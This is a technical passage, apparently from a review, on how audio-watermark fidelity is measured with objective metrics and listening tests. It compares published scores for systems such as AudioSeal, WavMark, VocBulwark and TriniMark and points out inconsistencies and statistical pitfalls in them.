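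A similar problem arises when only part of a clip carries a watermark. If the watermark covers one second of a ten-second clip, the average over the whole clip is a tenth of the distortion in the marked second. In *Speech Editing*, a review of software that replaces words in recordings, Kässmann, Liu and Liu (2024) note that researchers can compute MCD for the changed part, the unchanged part or the whole utterance, but they found only one study that examined all three.

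### How well MCD matches listeners

Kässmann and colleagues also criticise MCD for its weak connection to human judgement. MCD has no model of hearing apart from the mel scale. It ignores masking, so a change counts in full even when a louder sound covers it.

Results from Ding and colleagues show the limits of MCD. They tested systems that remove a smart speaker's own voice from a recording of its user. With a single interfering voice, one system had an MCD of 12.26 and another 7.85, but listeners rated their naturalness 1.95 and 1.99 out of 5. With several interfering voices, the first system had the lower MCD, at 6.57 against 7.53, and the difference between their ratings, 2.06 and 2.16, was still within the margin of error. In both tests, though, the system that listeners liked best also had the lowest MCD. *Effective Use of Variational Embedding Capacity in Expressive End-to-End Speech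 Synthesis* reports a strong correlation between the version of MCD with time warping and listeners' judgements of similarity.

These scores are far above those of typical watermarks, and most come from speech that a model generated from scratch. The evidence supports using MCD to detect when a watermark has changed the tone of a voice, but gives little reason to trust an MCD ranking of watermarks that all score below 1.

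### SI-SNR and ViSQOL

To compute SI-SNR from a host s and a watermarked clip w, the program first finds the volume setting α at which the host best matches the watermarked clip, and treats whatever difference remains as noise:

SI-SNR = 10 · log₁₀ ( ‖αs‖² / ‖αs − w‖² ), with α = ⟨s, w⟩ / ‖s‖²

Here ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared samples, and ⟨s, w⟩ is the sum of s times w over all samples. The result has the same physical meaning for every type of sound and closely tracks the strength of a given watermark, but it does not measure audibility.

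ViSQOL works on spectrograms, like MCD, but keeps their fine detail. It calculates how similar the two spectrograms are, with 1 for a perfect match, and converts the result to its MOS-LQO score. The speech mode takes audio at 16 kHz, uses only passages with active speech, and by default stretches the scale so that a perfect match scores 5. The audio mode is for general sound at 48 kHz.

A paper should therefore name the mode along with the score. Both modes mix stereo down to a single channel, so a watermark added to the left channel and subtracted from the right would cancel out and not affect the score. Like PESQ, ViSQOL can misjudge speech from generative models, as *ViSQOL v3* (2020) acknowledges.

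### Three measures on the same watermarks

The benchmark by Özer and colleagues, which its published version calls RAW-Bench, applies all three measures to the same unattacked clips. The clips include speech, music and environmental sound. An asterisk marks the versions that the researchers retrained on their own harsher attacks:

| System | SI-SNR | MCD | ViSQOL |
|---|---|---|---|
| SilentCipher | 49.13 dB | 0.25 | 4.98 |
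| WavMark | 35.89 dB | 0.62 | 4.91 |
| SilentCipher* | 31.80 dB | 1.04 | 4.88 |
| AudioSeal* | 23.60 dB | 0.49 | 4.95 |
| AudioSeal | 22.73 dB | 0.53 | 4.93 |
| Timbre | 21.91 dB | 1.74 | 4.59 |

SilentCipher scores best on every measure and Timbre scores worst, but the ranking of AudioSeal and WavMark depends on the measure. AudioSeal's SI-SNR is 13 dB lower than WavMark's, which means its change to the audio has about 20 times the power, yet AudioSeal scores slightly better on MCD and ViSQOL. Timbre and AudioSeal are less than 1 dB apart on SI-SNR, but Timbre's MCD is more than three times as high. This may be because Timbre puts its message entirely into the spectrogram's magnitudes, and MCD ignores phase.

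The paper does not state which version of MCD or which mode of ViSQOL it used. Scores as high as 4.98 would fit ViSQOL's speech mode, which would exclude everything above 8 kHz in the music. The paper also gives no margins of error. The 0.02 gap between AudioSeal and WavMark on ViSQOL is too small to interpret, though a tie would still be notable given the difference in power.

### How AudioSeal hides more power

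San Roman and colleagues built masking into AudioSeal's training. The training software splits the host and the watermark into frequency bands and cuts each band into short windows, so that the sound becomes a grid of tiles. In every tile it subtracts the host's loudness from the watermark's. Loudness here follows a broadcasting standard that filters the sound to imitate the ear's sensitivity. If l is the difference in one tile, the penalty, or *loudness loss*, is a weighted sum over all tiles:

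loss = Σ wᵢ · lᵢ, with wᵢ = e^(lᵢ) / Σ e^(lⱼ)

The weights are largest in the tiles where the watermark is loudest relative to the host. If the watermark is 40, 30 and 25 dB below the host in three tiles, the last one gets over 99 per cent of the weight. Making the watermark quieter where the host already covers it barely reduces the loss, so the network can leave power there for the detector to use.

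An example with two tiles shows why SI-SNR penalises this strategy. Suppose the host is at 60 dB in a tile with speech and 20 dB in a pause. One watermark stays 25 dB below the host, at 35 dB in the speech and −5 dB in the pause. Another is a steady hiss at 22 dB in both tiles. Nearly all the host's power is in the speech, so the overall SNR is about 25 dB for the first watermark and 35 dB for the second. But the hiss is 2 dB louder than the host in the pause, where a listener could easily hear it. The loudness loss is about −25 for the first watermark and +2 for the second, so training would favour the first.

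This probably explains much of AudioSeal's result, but besides the loudness loss, its training also minimises differences between mel spectrograms, from which MCD is computed. As with systems trained on PESQ, a good score on a measure close to the training objective is weaker evidence than it looks. MCD and ViSQOL both compare spectrograms, so their agreement about AudioSeal is also weaker evidence than two independent results would be.

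The pattern does hold on other recordings and with PESQ. San Roman and colleagues also tested both systems on generated speech:

| Source of the speech | System | SI-SNR | PESQ | ViSQOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seamless, German | AudioSeal | 23.35 dB | 4.244 | 4.688 |
| Seamless, German | WavMark | 38.93 dB | 3.982 | 4.515 |
| Voicebox, English | AudioSeal | 25.23 dB | 4.449 | 4.800 |
| Voicebox, English | WavMark | 39.63 dB | 4.211 | 4.695 |

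WavMark's ViSQOL score is 4.515 here and 4.91 in RAW-Bench, a larger difference than the one between the two systems in any of these tests. The recordings and settings affect the score at least as much as the watermark does, so a ViSQOL score from one paper is a poor baseline for another.

### Music and other sound

Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026), in *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, report speech and music separately. They used 40 spoken utterances and six music excerpts, each at three sample rates. Besides the systems already described, they tested a streaming version of AudioSeal and Perth, an open-source watermark that signals its presence but carries no payload. STOI and SI-SNR are averages over all the clips:

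| System | SI-SNR | STOI | PESQ, speech | PESQ, music |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SilentCipher | 44.1 dB | 0.9987 | 4.59 | 4.59 |
| WavMark | 35.9 dB | 0.9932 | 4.15 | 4.36 |
| AudioSeal | 27.0 dB | 0.9967 | 4.44 | 4.23 |
| AudioSeal, streaming | 26.6 dB | 0.9998 | 4.39 | 4.45 |
| Perth | 15.8 dB | 0.9931 | 4.38 | 4.48 |

Perth shows the same pattern as AudioSeal, but more strongly. Its SI-SNR is 20 dB lower than WavMark's, yet its PESQ on speech is higher. It also changed the overall loudness by 0.245 dB on average, about ten times as much as any other system tested. MCD would miss most of that change, and SI-SNR would remove it. A quarter of a decibel is unlikely to bother listeners, but measuring loudness takes little computation and would reveal a larger error.

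The two versions of AudioSeal show how a metric's frequency range can affect the result. They add about the same amount of power, yet the streaming version has an almost perfect STOI. Plots by Kazempourradi and colleagues show that the ordinary version concentrates its energy below about 2 kHz, while the streaming version's energy is mostly between 4 and 6 kHz, largely above the range that STOI measures. The higher STOI therefore does not show that the streaming version is harder to hear, and its PESQ on speech is slightly lower.

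On music, AudioSeal drops from second place to last. This is only weak evidence that it is poorly suited to music, because PESQ is a model of speech and there were only six excerpts. Kazempourradi and colleagues leave music PESQ out of their rankings for the same reason, so their main quality score covers only speech.

ViSQOL's audio mode, reported alongside SI-SNR and loudness, is the most suitable of these measures for music. MCD can reveal a change in overall tone, but it smooths away the individual notes, so a slightly mistuned chord might score almost as well as the original. There is even less evidence that any of these scores matches listeners' judgments for rain, traffic and other environmental sound, although SI-SNR keeps its physical meaning there.

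| Measure | Speech | Music | Other sound | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PESQ | Good for comparing strengths of one watermark | Unsuitable | Unsuitable | Sound above 8 kHz, slow changes in tone |
| STOI | Useful for spotting heavy damage | Unsuitable | Unsuitable | Sound above about 4.3 kHz, hiss in pauses, steady changes in tone |
| MCD | Useful for changes in tone | Overall tone only | Overall tone only | Phase, pitch, usually loudness, and timing if the program warps time |
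| SI-SNR | Useful for tracking strength | Useful for tracking strength | Useful for tracking strength | Whether anyone can hear the change |
| ViSQOL | Speech mode | Audio mode, at 48 kHz | Audio mode, with a listening check | Differences between stereo channels, and sound above 8 kHz in speech mode |
| Loudness change | Useful as an extra check | Useful as an extra check | Useful as an extra check | Everything except overall level |

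## Choosing a reference when the generator itself adds the watermark

Full-reference metrics compare marked audio with its unmarked host, but an in-generation watermark usually has no host because the marked clip is the first version of the audio to exist. The tester has to find or make a reference, and this choice can affect the score more than the watermark does. For example, the output of one marked vocoder has an MCD of 1.1 against one reference and 15.3 against another.

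### Three possible references

The closest substitute for a host is the same model's output with the watermark switched off and everything else unchanged, including the random seed, the number that fixes the model's random choices. *Learning to Watermark Speech Synthesis Against Model-Driven Reconstruction* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines fidelity relative to this reference for THRIVE, a watermark for text-to-speech models. If the two clips have the same timing and pitch, a low fidelity score means the watermark damaged the audio. But many speech models generate audio one token at a time, each influencing the next, so a watermark that changes one early token can change everything after it. For example, the unmarked model might pause after "appointment" in "Your appointment is on Monday", while the marked model reads straight on. The score will be low even if the two readings are equally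 good.

If the watermark is in the vocoder, the tester can instead use the unmodified vocoder's output for the same input as the reference. That input is usually a mel-spectrogram, which fixes the words and timing, so the two clips should line up. A low score therefore usually means damage, such as a faint buzz on every vowel, from either the message or the training that taught the vocoder to embed it. Diffusion vocoders start from random noise, so both versions must start from the same noise.

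Of the three references, only a natural recording of the sentence shows how far the final output is from real speech. However, the generator's own faults can also lower the score. If the vocoder gives every "s" a metallic edge, the score will be low with or without a watermark. This reference works best when the vocoder rebuilds a recording from the recording's own mel-spectrogram. It works badly for text-to-speech because the generated speech rarely has the same rhythm as the recording.

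Readers can sometimes narrow down the reference from the scores. *GAMW* (2026) reports a PESQ of 4.30 for a watermark in speech from the text-to-speech model CosyVoice2. Comparing that speech with a separate human reading of the same text would hardly give such a high score, so the reference was almost certainly an unmarked version of the same generated speech.

### VocBulwark: small modules in a frozen vocoder

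VocBulwark leaves the vocoder's parameters unchanged and adds a small network called an adapter. The adapter turns the payload into a vector, copies it to every time step of the clip, and blends it into the signal inside the vocoder, which then turns the altered signal into sound. A second network, the extractor, learns to read the payload from the finished waveform. Training gives little weight to sound quality at first, then raises that weight once the extractor reads 90 per cent of the bits correctly, and again at 95 per cent.

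Liu and colleagues ran their main tests with 100 bits in each one-second clip and also tried payloads of up to 2,000 bits per second. They call their reference "clean" or "original" speech, which must mean the natural recording. If it meant the unmodified output of the vocoder HiFi-GAN, that output would match the reference perfectly, because HiFi-GAN has no random input, but its PESQ is only 3.66.

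Because they also scored the unmodified vocoders, a reader can work out what the watermark changed. Each cell gives the score without the watermark and then with it:

| Vocoder | Test speech | PESQ | MCD | DNSMOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiFi-GAN | LJSpeech | 3.66 → 2.88 | 3.76 → 5.72 | 3.35 → 3.33 |
| BigVGAN | LJSpeech | 3.34 → 3.49 | 5.05 → 5.01 | 3.20 → 3.36 |
| HiFi-GAN | LibriTTS | 2.42 → 2.21 | 4.38 → 4.22 | 2.88 → 3.05 |
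| BigVGAN | LibriTTS | 3.62 → 3.58 | 4.07 → 3.98 | 3.17 → 3.33 |

On LJSpeech, the watermark lowers HiFi-GAN's PESQ by 0.78 points but seems to improve BigVGAN. A hidden message should not make speech closer to a recording. The adapter more likely learned to correct some of BigVGAN's faults, since its training rewarded closeness to the original speech. That training used LJSpeech, and on LibriTTS, which was not used for training, the watermark slightly lowers BigVGAN's PESQ. The difference between marked and unmarked speech therefore combines the effect of the message with the effect of extra training. Training the same adapter without a message would separate the two.

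The paper also gives results for two diffusion vocoders, DiffWave and PriorGrad. Their watermarked versions have the same PESQ, STOI and DNSMOS scores to four decimal places. This is very unlikely for two different vocoders, so the two sets of scores should count as one result at most.

AudioSeal's PESQ of 4.39 in the same comparison is 1.5 points higher than the marked HiFi-GAN's, but the watermarks don't account for the whole gap. AudioSeal is scored against the clip it started from, whereas HiFi-GAN loses almost a full point before anyone adds a watermark. A fair comparison would apply AudioSeal to HiFi-GAN's output and score both systems against the natural recording.

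### TriniMark: one system, three references

A diffusion vocoder starts with random noise and removes it step by step, guided by the mel-spectrogram, until speech remains. In *TriniMark*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) used two stages of training to make such vocoders embed a payload. They first trained a separate embedder and decoder on ordinary recordings, as for a post-hoc watermark. They then froze both and retrained the vocoder until the decoder could read the payload in its output. This second stage penalized both the decoder's errors and the difference between the vocoder's output and natural speech. The payload changed from batch to batch, so the finished vocoder can embed a different one for each user.

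The fidelity tests used 100 bits per one-second clip, and further tests went up to 500. Li and colleagues scored the results against natural speech and against the unmarked vocoder:

| Vocoder and speech | Measure | Unmarked against natural | Marked against unmarked | Marked against natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffWave, LibriSpeech | MCD | 15.25 | 1.12 | 15.34 |
| DiffWave, LibriSpeech | PESQ | 2.78 | 2.62 | 2.63 |
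| PriorGrad, LJSpeech | MCD | 5.51 | 2.09 | 5.60 |
| PriorGrad, LJSpeech | PESQ | 3.89 | 2.19 | 2.19 |
| PriorGrad, LibriSpeech | MCD | 34.88 | 1.96 | 12.03 |

They conclude from the first row that the vocoder causes most of the distortion and the watermark adds little. They mainly use the unmarked vocoder as the reference for the rest of the paper.

The first row also shows how a natural reference can hide watermark damage. The watermark changed the speech by 1.12, but the distance from natural speech rose by only 0.09. A rise about this small is expected if the watermark's change is unrelated to the vocoder's error, because the two then combine like the two shorter sides of a right-angled triangle, and √(15.25² + 1.12²) = 15.29. The same amount of watermark damage therefore moves the score less when the generator is worse.

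For PriorGrad on LJSpeech, the watermark lowers PESQ against natural speech from 3.89 to 2.19 but barely changes MCD. A reader who saw only the MCD would miss this large loss of predicted quality.

Some of the figures are also inconsistent with each other. MCD is a distance, so unless the program warps time to align the clips, the MCD between unmarked and natural speech cannot exceed the sum of their MCDs to the marked speech. In the last row, it is 34.88 and the sum is only 1.96 + 12.03 = 13.99, so the three scores probably do not all come from the same clips. The PESQ of the marked speech is also suspicious, because it differs by less than 0.01 between the two references in all nine combinations of vocoder and dataset. The PESQ program may have received the same reference file both times. A tester can avoid such doubts by generating every clip once, saving it, and scoring the saved file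 against each reference.

### LambdaMark: a mark in the content

*LambdaMark* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) is an intermediate case. It starts from an existing recording, so it has a host, but a vocoder rebuilds the entire waveform. The mark is meant to survive in any voice model trained on the marked recordings.

An encoder called Dasheng turns each second of the recording into 25 frames of 768 numbers. These numbers describe features such as speech sounds, intonation and voice, rather than the exact waveform. A small network converts the payload into a direction in this 768-dimensional space, and LambdaMark shifts every frame by the same amount in that direction. The vocoder turns the shifted numbers back into sound. To read the payload, the detector runs Dasheng on the suspect clip and averages the frames.

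The reference for ViSQOL was the original recording, while NISQA used no reference. On LibriSpeech, the averages over 100 clips were:

| System | ViSQOL | NISQA |
|---|---|---|
| AudioSeal | 4.94 | 4.49 |
| WavMark | 4.66 | 4.52 |
| LambdaMark, 16 bits | 4.52 | 4.68 |
| LambdaMark, 32 bits (default) | 4.44 | 4.66 |
| LambdaMark, 48 bits | 4.28 | 4.06 |

Li and colleagues explain that a lower ViSQOL score is expected because LambdaMark does not try to copy the original waveform. They take the high NISQA score as evidence that the speech still sounds natural. This is plausible, but the comparison also needs a row for recordings that went through Dasheng and the vocoder with no shift. Without it, we can't tell how much of the ViSQOL loss comes from rebuilding the speech, or whether the vocoder would have raised NISQA without the shift.

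Comparing the payloads partly separates the watermark's effect from that of the encoder and vocoder, which stay the same in all three versions. From 16 to 48 bits, the scores fall by 0.24 on ViSQOL and 0.62 on NISQA, and the watermark must be responsible for that decline. The default version shows little of the NISQA decline.

The researchers also transcribed the marked speech with five sizes of the speech recogniser Whisper and compared the transcripts with the original text. The average word similarity was 0.952, where 1 is a perfect match, which is 0.027 lower than for AudioSeal. They attribute most of the differences to punctuation. A word error rate that ignores punctuation would show whether any spoken words changed.

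### Harmless differences that lower a score

Full-reference programs can usually correct a constant delay, but small differences within words are harder to correct. If a generator renders a 120 Hz voice at 121 Hz, few listeners would notice the change of less than 1 per cent. But after half a second, the lowest harmonics of the two versions are in opposite phase, so one rises while the other falls. The 20th harmonic moves from 2,400 to 2,420 Hz and reaches opposite phase after only 25 milliseconds. Over a full second the two clips are almost uncorrelated, and SI-SNR drops sharply. Measures based on spectrograms are less sensitive to phase, but if a vowel starts 20 milliseconds late, they still compare loud frames with quiet ones.

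Speech-codec researchers met this problem first, when PESQ underrated neural codecs in the 2020 tests. Jassim, Skoglund and colleagues (2021) responded with *WARP-Q*, a metric that tolerates small shifts in timing and pitch. It removes silence and computes mel-cepstral coefficients, which MCD also uses. It then cuts the tested clip into 400-millisecond pieces and searches the whole reference for the section that best matches each one, allowing for some stretching and squeezing in time. The score is the median mismatch, so lower is better.

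WARP-Q's scores correlated most strongly with listeners' ratings on the eight codecs from the 2020 tests, at −0.89, compared with 0.71 for POLQA, 0.64 for ViSQOL and 0.49 for PESQ. WARP-Q's correlation is negative because a lower score means better quality. It had no such advantage on conventional codecs. In one older ITU test, its correlation was −0.88 and POLQA's was 0.96.

Eight codecs is a small sample, and these were the ones that had prompted the new metric. PESQ scores have since matched listeners' ratings well on neural codecs that stay closer to the waveform. WARP-Q is also too tolerant to be the main test of a watermark. It uses only frequencies up to 5 kHz, and a watermark made of small pitch or timing shifts might hardly affect the score. Because each piece of the marked speech can match any part of the reference, even phrases in the wrong order could score well. WARP-Q is more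 useful as a secondary check. If the PESQ score is low but the WARP-Q score indicates a close match, the marked speech may just be a different rendering.

### Scores without a reference

DNSMOS and NISQA need no reference. Both use neural networks trained on recordings that listeners had rated, and they predict the rating from the recording alone. DNSMOS was trained on ratings from a noise-removal competition. It gives separate scores for the speech, the background and the overall quality, so a paper should say which one it reports. The DNSMOS figures for VocBulwark are speech scores.

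These metrics suit in-generation watermarks because they don't count a different pause or intonation as damage. *Hidden in Plain Tokens* (2026) uses them for this reason, together with the *Fréchet Audio Distance*, which compares two sets of clips. A neural network converts each clip into a list of numbers, and the distance measures how much the averages and spread of these numbers differ between the sets. The paper compares watermarked and unwatermarked clips generated from the same prompts. The watermarked clips don't need otherwise identical unwatermarked versions, but a few badly damaged clips can have too little effect on the distance to be noticed.

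No-reference metrics measure how natural speech sounds, not how close it is to the intended speech, which is why a system that invented speech sounds could get the best scores in URGENT 2025. A watermark that made one speaker sound like another could go undetected for the same reason.

DNSMOS can also miss damage that a full-reference metric detects. In the VocBulwark comparison, Normspace, an older handcrafted watermark, has a PESQ of 2.83 and WavMark has 4.48, but their DNSMOS scores are nearly identical, at 3.14 and 3.13.

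### Training a model to fool the predictor

Close, Hain and Goetze (2024), in *Hallucination in Perceptual Metric-Driven Speech Enhancement Networks*, show what can happen when developers train on a no-reference score. They first built their own predictor of listeners' ratings. On three standard test sets its average correlation with the ratings was 0.91, compared with 0.82 for NISQA, so it was a good predictor by the usual test. They then trained a noise-removal network to raise the predictor's score, to match the spectrum of clean speech, or to do both. Sixteen people rated samples of the results from 1 to 5:

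| Training objective | Predictor's score | PESQ | Listeners' overall rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (noisy speech) | 0.58 | 1.97 | 3.67 |
| Match the clean spectrum | 0.65 | 2.99 | 4.42 |
| Equal weight on both | 0.77 | 2.65 | 3.63 |
| Raise the predictor's score | 0.88 | 1.43 | not reported |

The network in the last row scored well above clean speech, which scored 0.67, but its output was meaningless sound with a STOI of 0.41. The networks that combined both objectives kept the speech but added a speech-like noise in the first half-second of the clip, and the noise grew stronger as the predictor's weight increased. Close and colleagues suggest that the predictor had learned to associate this kind of sound with high quality.

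DNSMOS, which was not used in training, gave the meaningless output a lower overall score than the noisy speech, 2.42 against 3.36. A second predictor can therefore detect some outputs that exploit the first, although the researchers consider even 2.42 much too high. In the earlier CHiME-7 competition, a system trained to maximise DNSMOS had the best DNSMOS score, but listeners rated it lowest of the entries they heard.

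Even without such training, a rise in DNSMOS doesn't prove that a watermark is harmless. The output of one of the noise-removal networks scored 3.95 overall, above the 3.88 of the clean recordings, probably because the network removed breathing sounds. A watermarked vocoder that removed breaths might score higher for the same reason. This could partly explain the higher DNSMOS of VocBulwark with BigVGAN, but nobody has tested it.

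### A procedure for in-generation watermarks

The tester should first score the generator without a watermark, using the same prompts, software and clip lengths as for the marked speech. If the model makes random choices, the tester should also generate a second unmarked set with a different seed. If marked clips have a PESQ of 1.6 against unmarked clips, and the two unmarked sets also have a PESQ of 1.6 against each other, the low score reflects variation in the model's readings and is not evidence of watermark damage.

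If adding the watermark required retraining part of the generator, the retrained part needs its own unmarked baseline. Lee, Jeong and Liu (2026), in *Tokens Change, Structure Endures*, provide one for the speech model Moshi. Their watermark, Redwing, steers the choice of audio tokens and leaves the model unchanged. A rival, WMAR, also retrains the decoder that turns tokens into sound. UTMOSv2 is another no-reference predictor, and DNSMOS Pro is a smaller relative of DNSMOS:

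| Decoder | Watermark | UTMOSv2 | DNSMOS Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 3.15 | 4.38 |
| Original | Redwing | 3.05 | 4.47 |
| Retrained | None | 3.04 | 4.33 |
| Retrained | WMAR | 2.97 | 4.30 |

WMAR scores 0.18 lower than the original model on UTMOSv2, and 0.11 of that loss appears before anyone adds a watermark. An operator who deploys WMAR has to accept the whole 0.18, but a researcher who wants to improve it needs to know where the loss comes from.

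The next step is to report the difference for more than one predictor. Redwing lowers UTMOSv2 by 0.10 and raises DNSMOS Pro by 0.09, with a margin of error of at most 0.04 on each score. Reporting only one score could make the same watermark look like a harm or an improvement, depending on which was chosen. Lee and colleagues also left out Moshi's empty answers, which the predictors rate as very poor speech. Testers who do this should report how many clips they excluded for each system, in case the watermark itself causes more empty answers.

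Where a paired reference exists, results should include both full-reference and no-reference scores, along with a word error rate to catch changed words. Each score should be listed with its reference and payload. For VocBulwark with HiFi-GAN, a complete entry would read, "PESQ 2.88 with the watermark and 3.66 without, both against the natural recording, at 100 bits per one-second clip."

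## Checking the scores with listeners

Software scores only predict what people would hear, and different programs can give conflicting scores for the same clip. A listening test can settle such conflicts if its design fits the question and it collects enough answers.

### Three test designs

In an *ABX* test, A and B are the host and the watermarked clip, and X is a copy of one of them, chosen at random. The listener says which one X matches. Someone who hears no difference will guess right half the time on average. The test measures whether people can tell the two clips apart, not which they prefer.

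In *MUSHRA* (multi-stimulus test with hidden reference and anchor), a listener rates how good several unlabelled versions sound, from 0 to 100, and can play the original at any time. One of the unlabelled versions is the original again (the hidden reference), and another is deliberately poor (the anchor).

In a *comparative MOS* test, listeners judge which of two clips is better, and by how much. *TTSDS2* (2025), a benchmark for synthetic speech, uses seven ratings, from −3 if the first clip sounds far worse than the second to +3 if it sounds far better. It recommends the method for fine comparisons, where ordinary ratings may cluster near the top of the scale. But an average of 0 does not prove that a watermark is inaudible, because half the listeners may like the change and half dislike it.

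ABX is the best choice for a post-hoc watermark that is close to inaudible. It tests whether anyone can hear the mark, and guessing gives a score of 50 per cent on average, whereas ratings depend on how each person uses the scale. ITU (2015) describes MUSHRA as suitable for intermediate quality, which makes it more useful for watermarks that people can clearly hear.

ITU's *Methods for the subjective assessment of small impairments in audio systems* (2015) is a separate standard for changes that listeners would miss without carefully controlled conditions. Expert listeners hear the original and then two unlabelled clips, one of which is the original again. They identify the original and grade the other clip. This is a good alternative to ABX if the tester also wants to know how annoying the change is.

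ABX does not work for an in-generation watermark that changes how the model reads a sentence. Listeners would recognise X by a difference in pausing, even if both readings were equally good. Comparative MOS suits this case better.

### MUSHRA tests of AudioSeal and its rivals

AudioSeal's developers recruited people online to rate 100 ten-second speech clips, with at least 20 people rating each clip. Fernandez reports average scores of 80 for the original speech, 77 for AudioSeal and 72 for WavMark. The anchor, speech compressed to 1.5 kilobits per second with EnCodec, averaged 53.

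The margins of six or seven points on the two watermarks' scores are hard to interpret. With 2,000 independent ratings, the 95 per cent margin on an average could not exceed about 2.2 points, even if every rating were either 0 or 100. The published margins may reflect differences between listeners or clips. Since people in a MUSHRA test rate all versions of a clip side by side, it would be better to average the differences between each person's ratings of AudioSeal and WavMark, which removes the effect of some people giving higher marks to everything. Without those paired differences, we can't tell from the overlapping margins whether the gap between the two systems is reliable.

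The test in *XAttnMark* was much smaller, with eight five-second clips of speech and music and 12 listeners after exclusions. The original averaged about 95 and the anchor, which had everything above 3.5 kHz filtered out, about 25. The test included AudiowMark, an older handcrafted watermark that adjusts selected frequency bands. The table compares the approximate ratings with the software scores in the same paper:

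| System | Listeners' rating | PESQ | ViSQOL | SI-SNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AudiowMark | 94 | 4.59 | 4.72 | 27.88 dB |
| AudioSeal | 91 | 4.51 | 4.72 | 25.32 dB |
| XAttnMark | 91 | 4.43 | 4.56 | 29.00 dB |
| WavMark | 88 | 4.43 | 4.62 | 36.35 dB |
| Timbre | 80 | 4.29 | 4.63 | 26.45 dB |

PESQ ranks the systems in almost the same order as the listeners did. This is some evidence that PESQ can rank watermarks near the top of its scale, although the test had only five systems and a small panel, and some of the audio was music. ViSQOL ranks XAttnMark last, but listeners rated it about as highly as AudioSeal. SI-SNR is a poor guide here, since WavMark has by far the highest SI-SNR but the second-lowest listener rating.

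AudioSeal's rating is 77 in one test and about 91 in the other, but the ratings of the original audio differ by almost as much. A MUSHRA score therefore means little without the scores of the hidden reference and anchor from the same test.

### A louder watermark that resembles speech

Most watermarks are designed to be faint, which makes them easy for neural codecs and noise-removal software to discard. *Feature-Aligned Speech Watermarking for Robustness to Reconstruction Distortions* instead describes a watermark that has much more energy but sounds like the speech it is hidden in.

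The embedder passes the host through the encoder of SpeechTokenizer, a neural speech codec, and a small network works a 16-bit payload into the result. The codec's decoder then produces a near copy of the speech that carries the payload. Finally, another network mixes the spectrograms of the copy and the host:

marked = α · copy + (1 − α) · host

The network sets a separate α for each frequency in each frame. During training, one penalty steers the watermark towards moments when someone is speaking, and others account for masking and keep the speaker's voice recognisable.

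The researchers compared this system with five others on 600 clips, about an hour of speech in total. The last column gives the average bit accuracy after six neural systems had rebuilt or cleaned the audio:

| System | PESQ | STOI | SI-SNR | NISQA | Bit accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AudioSeal | 4.37 | 0.99 | 27.60 dB | 4.28 | 53% |
| WavMark | 4.10 | 0.99 | 36.87 dB | 4.21 | 51% |
| Timbre | 3.72 | 0.99 | 23.93 dB | 4.22 | 73% |
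| Feature-aligned | 3.03 | 0.95 | 12.16 dB | 4.31 | 97% |
| WMCodec | 2.31 | 0.91 | −0.62 dB | 4.22 | 59% |
| VoiceMark | 2.19 | 0.90 | 1.90 dB | 4.36 | 91% |

(Timbre's STOI of 0.99 adds to the doubts about the 0.715 that Zhu and colleagues measured.)

An SI-SNR of 12.16 dB means that the change has about a sixteenth of the power of the speech and 35 times the power of AudioSeal's change. Given this and a PESQ of 3.03, one would normally expect anyone to be able to hear the watermark.

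Twenty people did an ABX test with ten samples per system, and their accuracy was comparable for the feature-aligned watermark, WavMark and AudioSeal. ViSQOL fits this result better than PESQ does. The feature-aligned watermark's ViSQOL score was 4.44, second only to AudioSeal's.

The codec's copy keeps the host's words, voice and rhythm but changes the fine detail of the waveform, which probably explains the disagreement. SI-SNR counts all of that change as noise, and PESQ gives a lower score for small mismatches in loudness that a listener may accept as part of the voice.

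The PESQ scores partly matched the listeners' judgments. VoiceMark had the lowest PESQ score, and listeners also found it easier to tell from the original. NISQA, which does not use the host audio, gave VoiceMark the highest score.

The placement of the mark affects both fidelity and robustness. Removing the penalty that steers the mark towards speech lowered PESQ from 3.03 to 1.89 and average bit accuracy over all the attacks from 98 to 84 per cent. Removing the part of the decoder that reads the audio at several scales raised PESQ slightly, to 3.15, but lowered accuracy to 76 per cent.

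The ABX test is good evidence that PESQ exaggerates the damage, but it could easily miss a watermark that people hear occasionally. If each person judged each sample once, there were 200 answers per system. A score of 50 per cent would then have a 95 per cent margin of error of about 7 points, and the difference between two systems would have a margin of about 10 points.

### What 120 answers can show

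Suppose 12 people each judge ten clips in an ABX test, giving 120 answers. If everyone guesses, the expected number of correct answers is 60, with a standard deviation of √(120 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 5.5. Guessing would produce 69 or more correct answers about 6 per cent of the time, and 70 or more about 4 per cent of the time. The tester therefore needs at least 70 correct answers, or 58 per cent, to reject guessing at the 5 per cent level.

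Suppose the listeners' true rate of correct answers is 55 per cent, as it would be if they heard the watermark in one trial out of ten and guessed in the others (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55). The expected number of correct answers is then 66, and the chance of reaching 70 is about 26 per cent, so the test would miss the difference about three times in four.

A missed difference of this size can be serious, because it could mean that everyone always hears the watermark in one of the ten clips. The total would probably fall short of 70, but all 12 people would be right about that clip, which happens by chance only once in 4,096 tries. Testers should therefore report results for each clip as well as the total. With ten clips, at least 11 correct answers out of 12 on any one clip is strong evidence of an audible watermark, because the chance of seeing this on at least one clip would be about 3 per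 cent if everyone guessed.

Papers often treat a result that is not statistically significant as proof of good quality. In *DualMark* (2025), 16 people rated generated audio from 1 to 100. For one generator, the unmarked audio scored 62.19 and the audio with the paper's own watermark scored 60.68. *DualMark* calls these scores statistically indistinguishable and concludes that the watermark leaves fidelity intact. But with a larger generator, audio watermarked with AudioSeal scored 67.70 and the unmarked audio 64.23. A watermark is unlikely to improve the sound by three and a half points, so the ratings probably contain random errors of about that size, which could hide a real loss of one or two points.

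### Setting a limit on the difference

To show that a watermark is acceptable, the tester has to rule out differences large enough to matter. This is called *equivalence testing*. Before the test, the tester chooses the largest acceptable difference, called the equivalence bound. The watermark passes only if the data rule out anything larger.

*TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026), for example, tested a text watermark by asking three people to judge each of 6,000 pairs of answers from a language model, one marked and one unmarked. By majority vote, the marked answer won 643 times, the unmarked one won 620 times, and the rest were ties, which put the marked answers ahead by 0.4 percentage points.

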